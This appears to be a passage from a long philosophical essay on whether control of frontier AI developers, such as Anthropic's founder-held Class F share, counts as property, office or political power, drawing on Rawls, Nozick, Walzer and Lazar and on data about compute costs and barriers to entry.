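Lazar measures power by how strongly it affects someone (degree), how much of their life it covers (scope) and how many people it reaches (concentration). A small effect on each person can add up to a large effect on a population. Suppose ten million voters are evenly divided, and the owner of a popular assistant can change the votes of 0.2% of them. Each voter would hardly notice the influence, but 20,000 people would switch sides and the favoured party would win by 40,000 votes.

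Good intentions do not fully answer the objections to such power. Lazar holds that power must serve justified ends (the "what" standard), follow proper procedures ("how"), and be in the hands of people with the authority to exercise it ("who"). The "who" standard matters most here, and Lazar illustrates it with contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracing apps worked well on most phones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had built. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice.

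Lazar thinks that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from those people. Lazar adds that a society can meet the demands of social equality by giving everyone the same chance to influence these arrangements, even if some people never use it. This is close to Rawls's fair value of the political liberties, although Lazar does not apply it to seats on company boards.

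Michael Walzer gives another reason for separating such power from ownership in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), arguing that success in one area of life should not bring command in another. *Justice requires equality for equals and unequality for unequals*, in the Claremont Review of Books, gives the example that wealth should not be able to buy political office. Knoll, in *Michael Walzer’s Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, interprets the resulting equality as equal freedom from domination. One of Walzer's cases is Pullman, Illinois, a town that the railway-car manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. His company owned the houses and public buildings and ran the town without elected officials. In 1898 the state's highest court ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. Walzer agrees that nobody should govern a town by owning it,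 and argues that the same reasoning applies to large companies.

However, none of these writers asks for equal chances to become the boss. Anderson wants workers to have rights, easier exit and a voice in management. Lazar wants authority that derives from the people subject to it. A company could meet both demands without changing who may compete for its top positions, and opening those positions to competition would not by itself meet either demand.

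### Five hard cases

| Case | Duties and removal under public rules? | Can the holder sell it? | Can the people affected leave? | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant owner | Hardly any | Yes | Yes | Property |
| Newspaper proprietor | Hardly any | Yes | Readers can, voters cannot escape the effect on elections | Property, with political influence |
| Central banker | Yes | No | Not without leaving the currency | Office with political power |
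| Utility monopolist | Duties, but usually no removal | Yes | No | Property with political power under regulation |
| Leaders deciding whether to release an AI model | In part | Depends on the company | Customers can, bystanders cannot | A mixture |

The easiest case is a small restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an owner who hires relatives without advertising the jobs may be making a private choice. If the same owner refused to serve Black or Hispanic customers, this would plausibly be a public matter and a violation of equal opportunity. So others can object to some of the owner's conduct even though the property right is clear. Few people think strangers should be able to compete for the restaurant itself, but they can claim a fair chance to open their own.

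A newspaper proprietor owns a business, and freedom of the press protects what the paper prints. Rawls thought that a society could limit political spending to preserve the fair value of the political liberties, as long as the limits did not restrict the content of speech or burden some political groups more than others. By the same reasoning, a law could stop one proprietor from buying every newspaper in a country, but it would not follow that the job of editor must be open to all. If an AI developer's power comes mainly from its influence on opinion, fair value may likewise require only limits on the developer's size and on how it uses that influence.

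Central bankers hold an office that also carries political power, because interest rates affect everyone who uses the currency. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is now a trustee of Anthropic. The US president nominated him to chair the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirmed him, while Anthropic's existing trustees chose him for the trust. The Federal Reserve is not a model of fair equality of opportunity, since central bankers also tend to come from a narrow circle of economists and bankers. But voters could remove the politicians who appointed him as chair, and nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its trustees.

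The utility monopolist is the most awkward case for premise 2. Households cannot easily switch water companies, so their supplier has power over them. Most countries with private utilities set prices and require the company to serve everyone, but leave the choice of directors to the shareholders. The US Supreme Court accepted this approach in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago grain warehouses. It held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. A defender of founder control can therefore grant that AI developers have political power and argue that the remedy is regulation.

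This is a good reply if regulators can specify in advance what the company must do. It is fairly easy to state a price for clean water, but much harder to write a rule that settles which capabilities to develop, how much testing is enough, and which customers should get a powerful model first. The more a regulator leaves to the company's judgement, the more political power the company keeps. If regulators took over these decisions, they would hold positions of control themselves, and their offices would clearly fall under fair equality of opportunity.

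Release decisions combine features of all the other cases. Anthropic has chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it can keep its computing power for research and safety. That is an ordinary business decision, because anyone who wants an image generator can use another company's. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and so decided who would get a powerful tool before others did. People and institutions that had never dealt with the company, such as hospitals, had a stake in that decision, because attackers could use such a tool against them and they could not avoid the risk by declining to be customers.

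Control of a frontier AI developer seems to become more political as its lead grows, because its release decisions carry more power. If five developers have similar models, one company's refusal to release its own protects nobody for long, and its decision to release changes little. But when one company is a year ahead, its decision may settle the matter for everybody.

### A share with votes and no profits

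Ordinary shares combine a claim on profits with a vote, so it is hard to tell whether someone who controls a company through them holds property or an office. Anthropic's Class F share, by contrast, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, and the company cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

According to Lichtenberg, each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over this vote. If all seven did so, their combined stake would fall from about 10% of the company to about 0.2%, but they would still control a majority of the general vote. The Reuters report says founders can also lose their places for reasons unrelated to wealth, such as quitting, dying or being removed for "cause", as well as by selling too many shares. A restaurant owner, by contrast, still owns the restaurant after they stop working there.

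These terms make the founders' position look like an office. They hold it while they serve and lose it if they leave. The company justifies it by their fitness as stewards of its mission, which is a reason to trust someone with a responsibility but an odd defence of a possession. But some features of property remain. The founders can name successors, outside shareholders cannot remove them, and the rule against selling too many shares keeps a small link between votes and ownership. The founders also need not vote as others wish, since Delaware law generally lets stockholders vote in their own interest, although it places some duties on those with a controlling vote.

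The legal scholar Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means anticipated part of the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They observed that in large American companies, scattered shareholders had kept the profits while managers had taken control. They argued that the traditional defence of property fit neither group, since shareholders no longer managed anything and managers controlled wealth that was not theirs. In their view, this left the community free to demand that corporations serve society as a whole. Class F takes this separation further by making it an explicit term of a single share, whereas Berle and Means described a drift in business practice.

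The law can make control itself a form of property, like a patent or a right of way. But Rawls protected personal property because people need it for their independence, and nobody needs 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic for that. The founders' income wouldn't fall directly if someone else held the Class F share, though control may help them protect the value of their other shares. Opening this vote to competition would therefore interfere with their property much less than confiscating their stock.

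### What remains of premise 2

If control is an office, premise 2 is true as it stands. Fair equality of opportunity then applies to each position, and founders who admit only people they already know have to justify excluding others.

If control is property, premise 2 is false of individual positions, because nobody has a claim to compete for a particular founder's share. A weaker version still holds, because the second principle governs the rules that make such ownership possible. Rawls might accept one company with a Class F share in a society where many people could start a rival. He would have more reason to object if every frontier developer had a similar arrangement and nobody without a fortune could start another. The complaint would be about company law, inheritance and competition policy, and its strength would depend on how hard it is to enter the industry.

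If control is political power, the critic of closed control can rely on fair value instead of premise 2. Fair value belongs to the first principle, so Rawls's doubts about ranking fair opportunity above income do not affect it. Founders also could no longer defeat the claim just by appealing to freedom of association, because the two claims would have the same rank and a society would have to adjust them to each other. But the critic must extend fair value beyond governments, relying on a definition of political power that Rawls did not use. On a stricter reading, fair value would only stop developers from using their wealth and models to dominate elections and lawmaking.

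Treating control of advanced AI as political power would also change what counts as a remedy. Arrangement A, in which anyone can compete for the controlling seats, satisfies fair equality of opportunity. It may still fail to secure the fair value of the political liberties, since a fairly chosen board that ignores everyone else leaves most citizens with no influence. Altman's proposal that key decisions go through democratic processes would come closer to securing it, even if the board seats were not open to competition.

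The mixed view seems to fit the facts best. The founders' claim on profits is property, and a society can tax it under the difference principle. Their votes and the trustees' seats are closer to offices, although the rules that define them are partly private. Decisions that bystanders cannot escape, such as releasing a model that could help attackers, involve political power in the wider sense. Anthropic's share classes show that the law can separate profits from votes, since its strategic partners share in profits but have no general votes, and the founders' special share gives them votes but no claim on profits. On this view, Premise 2 covers the votes and the seats, and the case for covering them is stronger the more their holders decide for people who never bought a share or a subscription.

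## Founders' claims to the positions they create

Anthropic's founders did not take an existing position from anyone, and outsiders would have had no better chance of running the company if the founders had all stayed in their previous jobs. Founders can give this reply to anyone who complains of being excluded. If the reply is good, premise 4 of the argument is false, because founders' claim to the positions they created overrides fair equality of opportunity.

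### Nozick's entitlement theory

Robert Nozick supplied the theory behind this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought a legitimate state may only protect rights to life, liberty, property and contract.

*Distributive Justice*, a chapter of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), sets out three principles. The principle of acquisition covers how someone comes to own an unowned thing, the principle of transfer covers how it passes to others by exchange or gift, and the principle of rectification covers what to do about past theft, fraud and similar wrongs. A distribution is just if everyone acquired their holdings justly or received them justly from someone entitled to them. Nozick compares this to logic, where valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion. But the just steps must actually have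 happened, so a thief isn't entitled to his victims' money just because they could have given it to him.

He contrasts this with "patterned" principles, which require holdings to vary with some characteristic such as need or merit. Fair equality of opportunity has a similar form, though it concerns chances instead of holdings. It requires chances to vary with talent and willingness, not class.

Nozick's best-known example begins with any distribution of money that seems fair. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract for 25 cents from every home ticket. A million people come, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to hand them over. People who stayed at home still have what they had, so Nozick asks how they could complain. He concludes that a state could preserve the original distribution only by continually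 forbidding such payments or taking the money back. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2022), an article in a libertarian journal, adds that nobody in the story is poor at the start, and that afterwards the fans are all equally poorer and people who dislike basketball are a middle class between them and Chamberlain.

He did not apply this to company control, but it seems to fit a founder's votes about as well as a player's wages. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' majority. In November, new investors bought ordinary shares at $83 each, although the company had warned in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it. The buyers wanted the shares on those terms, as the fans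 wanted to see Chamberlain play.

Nozick also attacks the picture of life as a race, which gives equal opportunity much of its appeal. A race is unfair if some runners start nearer the finish or carry weights. Nozick objects that life has no common finishing line and no judge awarding a prize. People give things to one another for their own reasons and mostly don't care what handicaps the recipient has overcome. He imagines that the woman he later married had turned down another suitor because Nozick was cleverer and better looking, and asks whether that suitor could rightly make other people pay for his cosmetic surgery. Levelling chances uses money and effort that belong to somebody, and Nozick denies that anyone has a right to what other people own.

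Robert Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that goods do not fall from heaven like manna but "come into being already held", or with agreements already in place about who will hold them, so nobody ever faces the question of how to distribute them. Founders can make the same argument about the positions they create.

Hinton (1996), in *Foundations of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that an economy, unlike a cake at a party, is not a stock of unowned goods waiting to be shared out. Principles of justice still apply, because property law, taxation and education determine which holdings arise and how they change hands. A society can therefore ask whether its rules for creating and keeping a position are fair, even if the position was never vacant and open to applicants.

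### Markets, economic liberty and association

The legal scholar Richard Epstein defends rights close to Nozick's, arguing that they make people better off over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that laws against discrimination are costly to enforce, because accusations are easy to make and hard to prove, and that competition already pushes firms to hire the best applicant. Because he justifies these rights by their results, Epstein allows exceptions. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may shelter in a stranger's cabin without permission but must pay for any damage.

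Epstein's argument works better for ordinary hiring than for positions of control. A firm that hires weak engineers loses money until it changes its methods or managers, but a founder with a majority of the votes can lose a great deal of money and stay in charge. Epstein has also defended the old duty of monopolists such as railways to serve everyone on reasonable terms. He might therefore accept limits on an AI developer with no serious competitors, though the duty protects customers rather than people who want the founder's job.

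The political philosopher John Tomasi argues in *Free Market Fairness* (2012) that the freedom to own a business and make contracts is a basic liberty, because people shape their lives partly through their economic choices. One of his examples is a woman who leaves college, saves up and opens her own dog-grooming shop. If Tomasi is right, founders' economic liberties take priority over fair equality of opportunity in Rawls's own ordering of principles, whether or not Nozick is right.

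Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rights Theory* (2016) compares two hypothetical bans, each of which would raise the income of the worst off. Rawls would forbid a ban on Catholicism but allow a ban on joint-stock companies. Nozick asked why economic liberty should get so much less protection.

Rawls's answer, that people can develop their moral powers without owning companies, is hard to accept if it means that the dog groomer's shop doesn't matter. But a critic of closed control can agree with Tomasi that the shop matters. Its owner values building and running something of her own, and an outsider who wants to start a rival AI developer has the same interest. It is much less clear that self-direction requires special shares that let a founder outvote the people who paid for the company. From the 1920s to the 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies with unequal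 votes. Nozick would not have objected, because the exchange was a private body, but Tomasi would have to say whether founders in those decades lacked something essential to directing their own lives.

Freedom of association is harder to set aside, because Rawls did count it as basic. If the law made the founders of a small group accept strangers as equals, they could fairly say it had dissolved the group they formed. American courts protect some associations more than others. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000) the Supreme Court let the Scouts exclude a gay scoutmaster, because it thought including him would interfere with their message. In *Hishon v. King & Spalding* (1984) it let a lawyer sue the firm that had refused to make her a partner, and rejected the firm's appeal to freedom of association. An AI developer sells products and employs thousands of people, so the law firm seems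 the closer comparison, but founders with strong views about safety also have something in common with the Scouts.

The freedom to choose one's colleagues does not obviously include a right to hold a majority of the votes in a public company. If shareholders could outvote Anthropic's founders, the founders would still be free to leave together and start another company.

### What the founders made and what they used

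The founders' main reply can be broken into four claims:

1. They created the position.
2. They created it from things they had a right to use.
3. They may keep it however powerful it becomes.
4. They may choose who holds it next.

The claim that founders created the positions they hold is only partly true of Anthropic. The founders created the company in 2021, but their controlling share dates from 2026, when the company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Being there at the start also did not guarantee a say over the share, since Ben Mann was there and was excluded. A follower of Nozick can accept this, because Nozick's theory does not require holdings to reward contribution. It is enough that the people entitled to issue the share agreed to issue it. But then the founders' claim to the share rests mainly on that agreement, and much less on their having created the company.

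Agreements about votes depend on law. Rawls thought that people who do what a just system of rules rewards have a legitimate expectation of the reward, but he did not think that such expectations could show that the rules are just. If company law wrongly lets founders keep control indefinitely, their reliance on it is a reason to change the law gradually, with notice and perhaps compensation, but not to leave it alone. Even Delaware's existing rules aren't guaranteed to last, because the state's corporation statute reserves the legislature's power to amend it and makes every amendment part of every company's charter.

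Nozick would reply that rights come before institutions, so a legislature cannot make a holding unjust by changing the law. This is persuasive for someone's labour or a table they built, but less so for 50.1% of the votes in a Delaware corporation, because nobody could hold those votes without a statute that defines them.

The second claim, about what founders had a right to use, is harder to defend because others supplied so much. Publicly funded bodies, including the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, supported neural network research when few companies were interested. The US government awarded the chipmaker TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards factories in Arizona, and since 2022 it has restricted the sale of the most advanced chips to China, which holds back some of the American developers' competitors. Developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing.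 Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books.

Defenders of the entitlement view can answer most of these objections. Published research was open to everybody, and a baker who uses public roads does not have to let strangers compete for the bakery. Governments have obstructed developers as well as helped them. In August 2026, for example, a federal court ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic with a supply-chain designation. The settlement with authors seems to be rectification as Nozick intended it, since the victims get money but no claim to a vote.

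Public support therefore seems a better argument for taxing AI developers than for opening their boards. The trade restrictions are different, because Nozick lists forcibly excluding others "from competing in exchanges" as one way a holding can become unjust. A founder whose lead depends on such exclusion cannot trace it entirely to free choices, even if the policy has security reasons.

### Nozick's limit on acquisition

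The third claim is that founders may keep their position however powerful it becomes. Nozick's theory limits this with a condition he adapted from John Locke, who let people take unowned things as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. Nozick observes that this condition, read strictly, could rule out all property. The last person to take a plot leaves none for the next person, so that taking was wrong. The person who took the plot before it then left nobody else able to take one permissibly, so that taking was wrong too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier taking, back to the first.

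Nozick distinguishes two ways an acquisition can make others worse off. They can lose the chance to acquire a thing of that kind, or they can lose the free use of something they could use before. His proviso on acquisition counts only the second loss, and it also ignores losses from ordinary competition. So neither an outsider who never had a chance at a founder's seat nor a translator who loses customers to a chatbot can appeal to it.

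Nozick's examples show how little his proviso on acquiring property forbids. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of theirs. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it, because nobody is worse off than if the drug did not exist. Frontier models mostly resemble the drug, because copying a book to train a model leaves the book available to others, and other developers can try to build a similar model.

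A model starts to resemble the water hole if people need it to escape a danger that such models created. Suppose developers' models help criminals attack hospitals, and only one restricted model can find the hospitals' weaknesses in time. A hospital without access is worse off than it would have been if nobody had built any of the models. Nozick adds that owners may not violate the proviso by acting together, so the developers could not escape it on the grounds that none of them did the damage alone. This application goes beyond what he wrote, and his theory would entitle the hospital to access or compensation, not a chance to run the company.

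Nozick's reasons for thinking that private property usually satisfies the proviso bear on who controls that property. One is that, when many people own resources separately, someone with a new idea doesn't have to convince "one person or small group" to try it. If a handful of founders control every frontier developer, someone with a new idea for frontier AI has to convince one of them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 to the claim that people who stayed at home lost nothing when Chamberlain got rich. He argued that great wealth gives its owner power over everyone else, including children who were not yet born when the fans paid. This objection is stronger against founders' votes than against Chamberlain's money, because the votes exist to give control. Flanigan uses Chamberlain to argue against equal outcomes but still defends equality of moral standing. Someone can therefore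 accept Nozick's verdict on the money and still object to a lasting relationship of command.

Limiting such power need not constantly interfere with private choices. According to Pomona College's notes on Nozick, a law requiring equal pay for equal work would restrict contracts without stopping anyone from spending money on basketball. Likewise, a law that ended founders' extra votes after some years would not stop anyone from paying for Claude.

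### Choosing the next holder

Nozick complains that most theories of justice focus on who should receive things and neglect the giver. He thinks people with a right to hold something also have a right to choose who holds it in their place. On this view, a founder is as free to leave a friend a controlling vote as to leave them a house.

But Nozick admits some discomfort about unequal chances. Unlike a parent leaving a bequest to a child, a giver often doesn't care about a particular person and will deal with anyone who meets a condition, such as being able to do a job. It might then seem unfair that some people had less chance to meet the condition, and giving them an equal chance would violate no entitlement of the giver. Nozick rejects this complaint, mainly because equalising chances requires taking resources from others.

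Anthropic says its founders are good stewards of its mission. If they must hand their power to people who are also good stewards, that condition is general, and the founders have less reason to resist a search that considers everyone who might meet it. Such a search costs very little compared with equalising everyone's education, so Nozick's objection about resources has less force here. Founders who simply want to hand the vote to people they like can avoid this difficulty, but they would have to give up the argument from stewardship.

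Another argument against inherited control concerns children's opportunities. de Marneffe (2024) points out that a society could begin with a fair distribution, allow only voluntary exchanges, and still end up with some children enjoying large advantages over others. Nobody would have wronged anybody, but the unequal opportunities may violate the claims on society of the children, who were not parties to the exchanges. A founder's successor is in the same position as the luckier child, because the successor receives a role that already existed and that somebody else could have filled.

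Pennsylvania offers a rough precedent. Charles II granted the colony to William Penn in 1681, and Penn's sons inherited the right to appoint its governor. Unlike his sons, Penn could at least say that he had organised the colony, although the Lenape already lived on the land. In 1779, after the Revolution had ended the family's rule, the state legislature took over the family's unsold public lands for £130,000 in compensation and left the Penns their private estates. It treated governing power and private wealth separately, and the heirs kept only the wealth.

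### A firm that grows to a billion users

A founder who starts an AI company with nine friends owes strangers no chance at her own job, and probably not much chance at the other nine. American law reflects a similar view, since the main federal statute against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least fifteen workers.

By the time a founder's company has 500 employees, it is hiring people she has never met, and applicants can reasonably expect it to judge them on merit. That expectation doesn't give anyone a claim to her own position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a firm may even fill its senior posts entirely from within, as long as entry-level jobs are open to all.

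The company then lists its shares, and investors accept a special share that gives its founder most of the votes. She did not have this position when she started. The investors can't complain, because they agreed to it, and other people have little to complain about as long as several rivals sell similar products.

Later the founder's company has a billion users and a model a year ahead of everyone else's. Every user signed up voluntarily, and no single sign-up made her control unjust, as a defender of entitlement will point out. But a society can periodically review how much power she has accumulated without having to identify a wrongful transaction, much as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) proposes to tax Chamberlain a little more each year instead of reversing the ticket sales. People who never used the product now have a claim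 to limits on her power, some influence over her decisions, or an end date for her control. They do not yet clearly have a claim to compete for her position, since regulation might satisfy their claim.

Finally she retires and gives the special share to one of her original nine friends. Outsiders can now say, as they could not at the start, that the position already exists, that its new holder did not create it, and that they had no chance to be considered for it.

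| Stage | Claim against the founder's control | Claim to be considered as successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ten employees | None | Hardly any; people can start their own firm |
| 500 employees | None | Weak; mostly a claim of employees to fair promotion |
| Listed, with close rivals | Weak | Moderate |
| A billion users and a year's lead | Strong, but about power more than opportunity | Strong |

The claim about succession applies even to a company with ten employees, because the successor did not create the position there either. But so little depends on the position that a society can leave the matter to inheritance taxes. The claim becomes stronger as the position gains power and as it becomes harder to start a rival company. The founder's own claim weakens as her power comes to depend less on what she built at the beginning, though it probably never disappears while she holds the position.

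### The end date on Anthropic's founder share

A time limit would recognise both claims. Nozick objects that if the state may, after some period, take back what people freely gave, it might as well confiscate it at once. Patents suggest an answer. A patent lets an inventor exclude others from something that would not have existed without the invention, yet it expires, usually after twenty years. Nozick himself defends expiry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He argues that somebody else would probably have made the invention eventually, so a patent should last roughly as long as that would have taken.

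The same test would protect the founders of AI developers only briefly, because competitors have often matched one another's leading models within months. The test is imperfect for control of a company, which also involves years of building an organisation, but it gives a reason for founders' privilege that applies only for a limited time.

Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses 90 days after the fifth of the company's seven founders leaves. If each founder had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the share would last about 22 years on average. At 10%, it would last about 11. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing.

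The rule ties the power to the company's founders, which the founders' reply would justify. Successors they name could not preserve the share by themselves after the fifth founder left. But the founders can choose those successors privately, and the limit depends on founders leaving, so seven healthy founders who like their work could keep control for decades.

After the lapse, ordinary shareholders would fill the three seats that the founders now control, so the position would still not be open to everyone. According to Lichtenberg, the non-voting shares that partners such as Amazon and Google hold also become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. An outsider could then win one of the three seats, but would need the support of people who own a great deal of stock.

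## Money and computing power as barriers to entry

People who cannot win a position of control at Anthropic or OpenAI may still start a rival. No law reserves advanced AI for existing companies, and Anthropic itself was founded by researchers who left OpenAI. If this route is open in practice, it greatly weakens premise 3 of the argument, that positions of control over frontier AI are not fairly open, because someone excluded by one developer could win the same kind of position elsewhere.

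The reply works well for bakeries, which are cheap to open. It gets weaker as the cost of entry rises, and the cost of entering frontier AI has risen very fast.

### The price of a rival

The best-known cost of an AI model is its final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of a frontier run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

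The final training run accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing an advanced model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. A newcomer who followed the same path but budgeted only for final training runs would have about a tenth of the money needed for computing.

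Spending has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A rival could rent computing power instead of building its own data centres, which cost about $38 billion up front for a one-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But renting at their scale is also expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

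The scale that a rival must match also keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow about elevenfold while a company spent two years matching today's largest site. Known construction plans imply slower growth, to about 2.5 times the current record by January 2028.

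Established developers can pay these bills because investors give them enormous sums. SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026). Anthropic broke that record in November, raising about $119.5 billion before fees, including extra shares for the underwriters and a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the sales would cover about 13% of those commitments.

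These sums overstate the cost of getting started, because a new company doesn't have to raise $120 billion at once. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, brought in $124 million, about a thousandth of what it raised in November 2026, and investors added more as its models improved. Getting started has become more expensive, though. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion before it had released a product.

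### Suppliers that own part of their customers

The seven companies in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help rent it, and has now bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

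Some of the money was an advance on earlier promises. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more in financing on certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion in shares reduced that amount to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as it delivered its chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts towards that total.

The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, so they do not give the suppliers a position of control. But they might disadvantage a newcomer, who would have to buy chips and rent capacity from companies that profit when its established competitor does well. In a 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that earlier partnerships of this kind could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it harder for an AI company to change cloud providers.

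Suppliers also have reasons to help newcomers. A chipmaker with many customers is in a stronger position than one that depends on two or three, and Nvidia has invested in several competing developers. Google sells computing power to Anthropic even though their models compete. The shareholdings justify scrutiny, but they aren't evidence that any supplier has turned a rival away.

### Companies that have caught up

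The best evidence that anyone may start a rival is that several people have done so. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all began in 2023 and reached or came close to the frontier within a few years. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points when it launched in October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

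Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from the United States. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

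The gap has stayed fairly stable even though the leaders' budgets have multiplied. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, it was six to seven months in October 2026.

Catching up can also be much cheaper than leading. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and that Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. These sums are about 3% and 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Followers can skip many experiments because they can learn what works from published research, rumours and the leaders' products. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, a technique called distillation.

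If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Entry is possible, but the successful entrants had unusual backers. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, Elon Musk founded xAI, and Alibaba invested in Moonshot. Amazon, which made Ergo, is one of the largest companies in the world. Arcee AI, an American start-up, is a partial exception. Raschka (2026) writes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that he had not been following the company until it released a model with 400 billion parameters in January 2026. High scores also don't guarantee income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

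The short gap between leading AI developers and their rivals limits the leaders' power more than it makes their top positions easier to get. A leader's decision to withhold a capability matters less if a rival will soon match it, but someone who wants to be one of the leader's directors has no better chance than before.

### Whether fair opportunity covers capital

Because Rawls wrote about offices and positions, and a loan is neither, someone could argue that fair opportunity applies to hiring but not to funding.

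Even formal equality of opportunity applies to raising money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a market economy it requires banks to accept loan applications from anyone and choose among them by expected profit. It also applies when companies sell shares or bonds, and investors violate it if they avoid a company out of prejudice against its chief executive's race or sex.

An investor might satisfy this rule and still favour the rich. The encyclopedia describes a law firm choosing between two applicants, one of whom is the better lawyer, while the other has wealthy friends who will become clients. The firm hires the second because she will earn it more money, and it is unclear whether this violates formal equality. A venture fund reasons in much the same way when it backs a founder because her contacts will bring in more investors.

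Rawls's requirement is stricter, because it also rules out family money improving someone's chance of becoming a founder. According to the encyclopedia, fair equality of opportunity, read strictly, condemns significant advantages from gifts and inheritance. The encyclopedia adds that the principle would require society to remove extreme inequality in one generation if it made equal opportunity impossible in the next.

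In his later work, Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads ownership of capital widely from the start so that a small group cannot control the economy. He contrasted it with a welfare state that leaves capital in few hands and pays the poor afterwards. Generous benefits from a few AI developers would look more like the welfare state. That comparison is an extrapolation, as is the use here of the encyclopedia's points about lending.

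Fair equality of opportunity covers access to capital wherever people need capital to reach a position, but it does not entitle anyone to funding. Frontier AI is so expensive that only a few people could ever found a company to develop it, even if investors chose fairly. The expense makes these positions scarce, but they are closed only to the extent that class or connections decide who gets funded.

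Even a fair chance to found an AI developer would not replace a fair chance at a seat at an existing one. Founding a company requires a talent for raising money and recruiting engineers, and a former judge, an auditor or a trade union leader might make an excellent trustee of Anthropic without either talent. Conversely, open elections to Anthropic's board would do little for an engineer with an idea that no existing developer will try. The engineer's complaint is about the distribution of capital, which is part of the basic structure, while the would-be trustee can object to the rules of one particular body.

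### Who becomes an inventor and who gets funded

Nobody appears to have studied the family backgrounds of AI founders systematically, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. The largest study, *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), linked the patent records of 1.2 million inventors to tax records, which showed the parents' incomes for younger inventors. About 8 of every 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 from families with below-average incomes.

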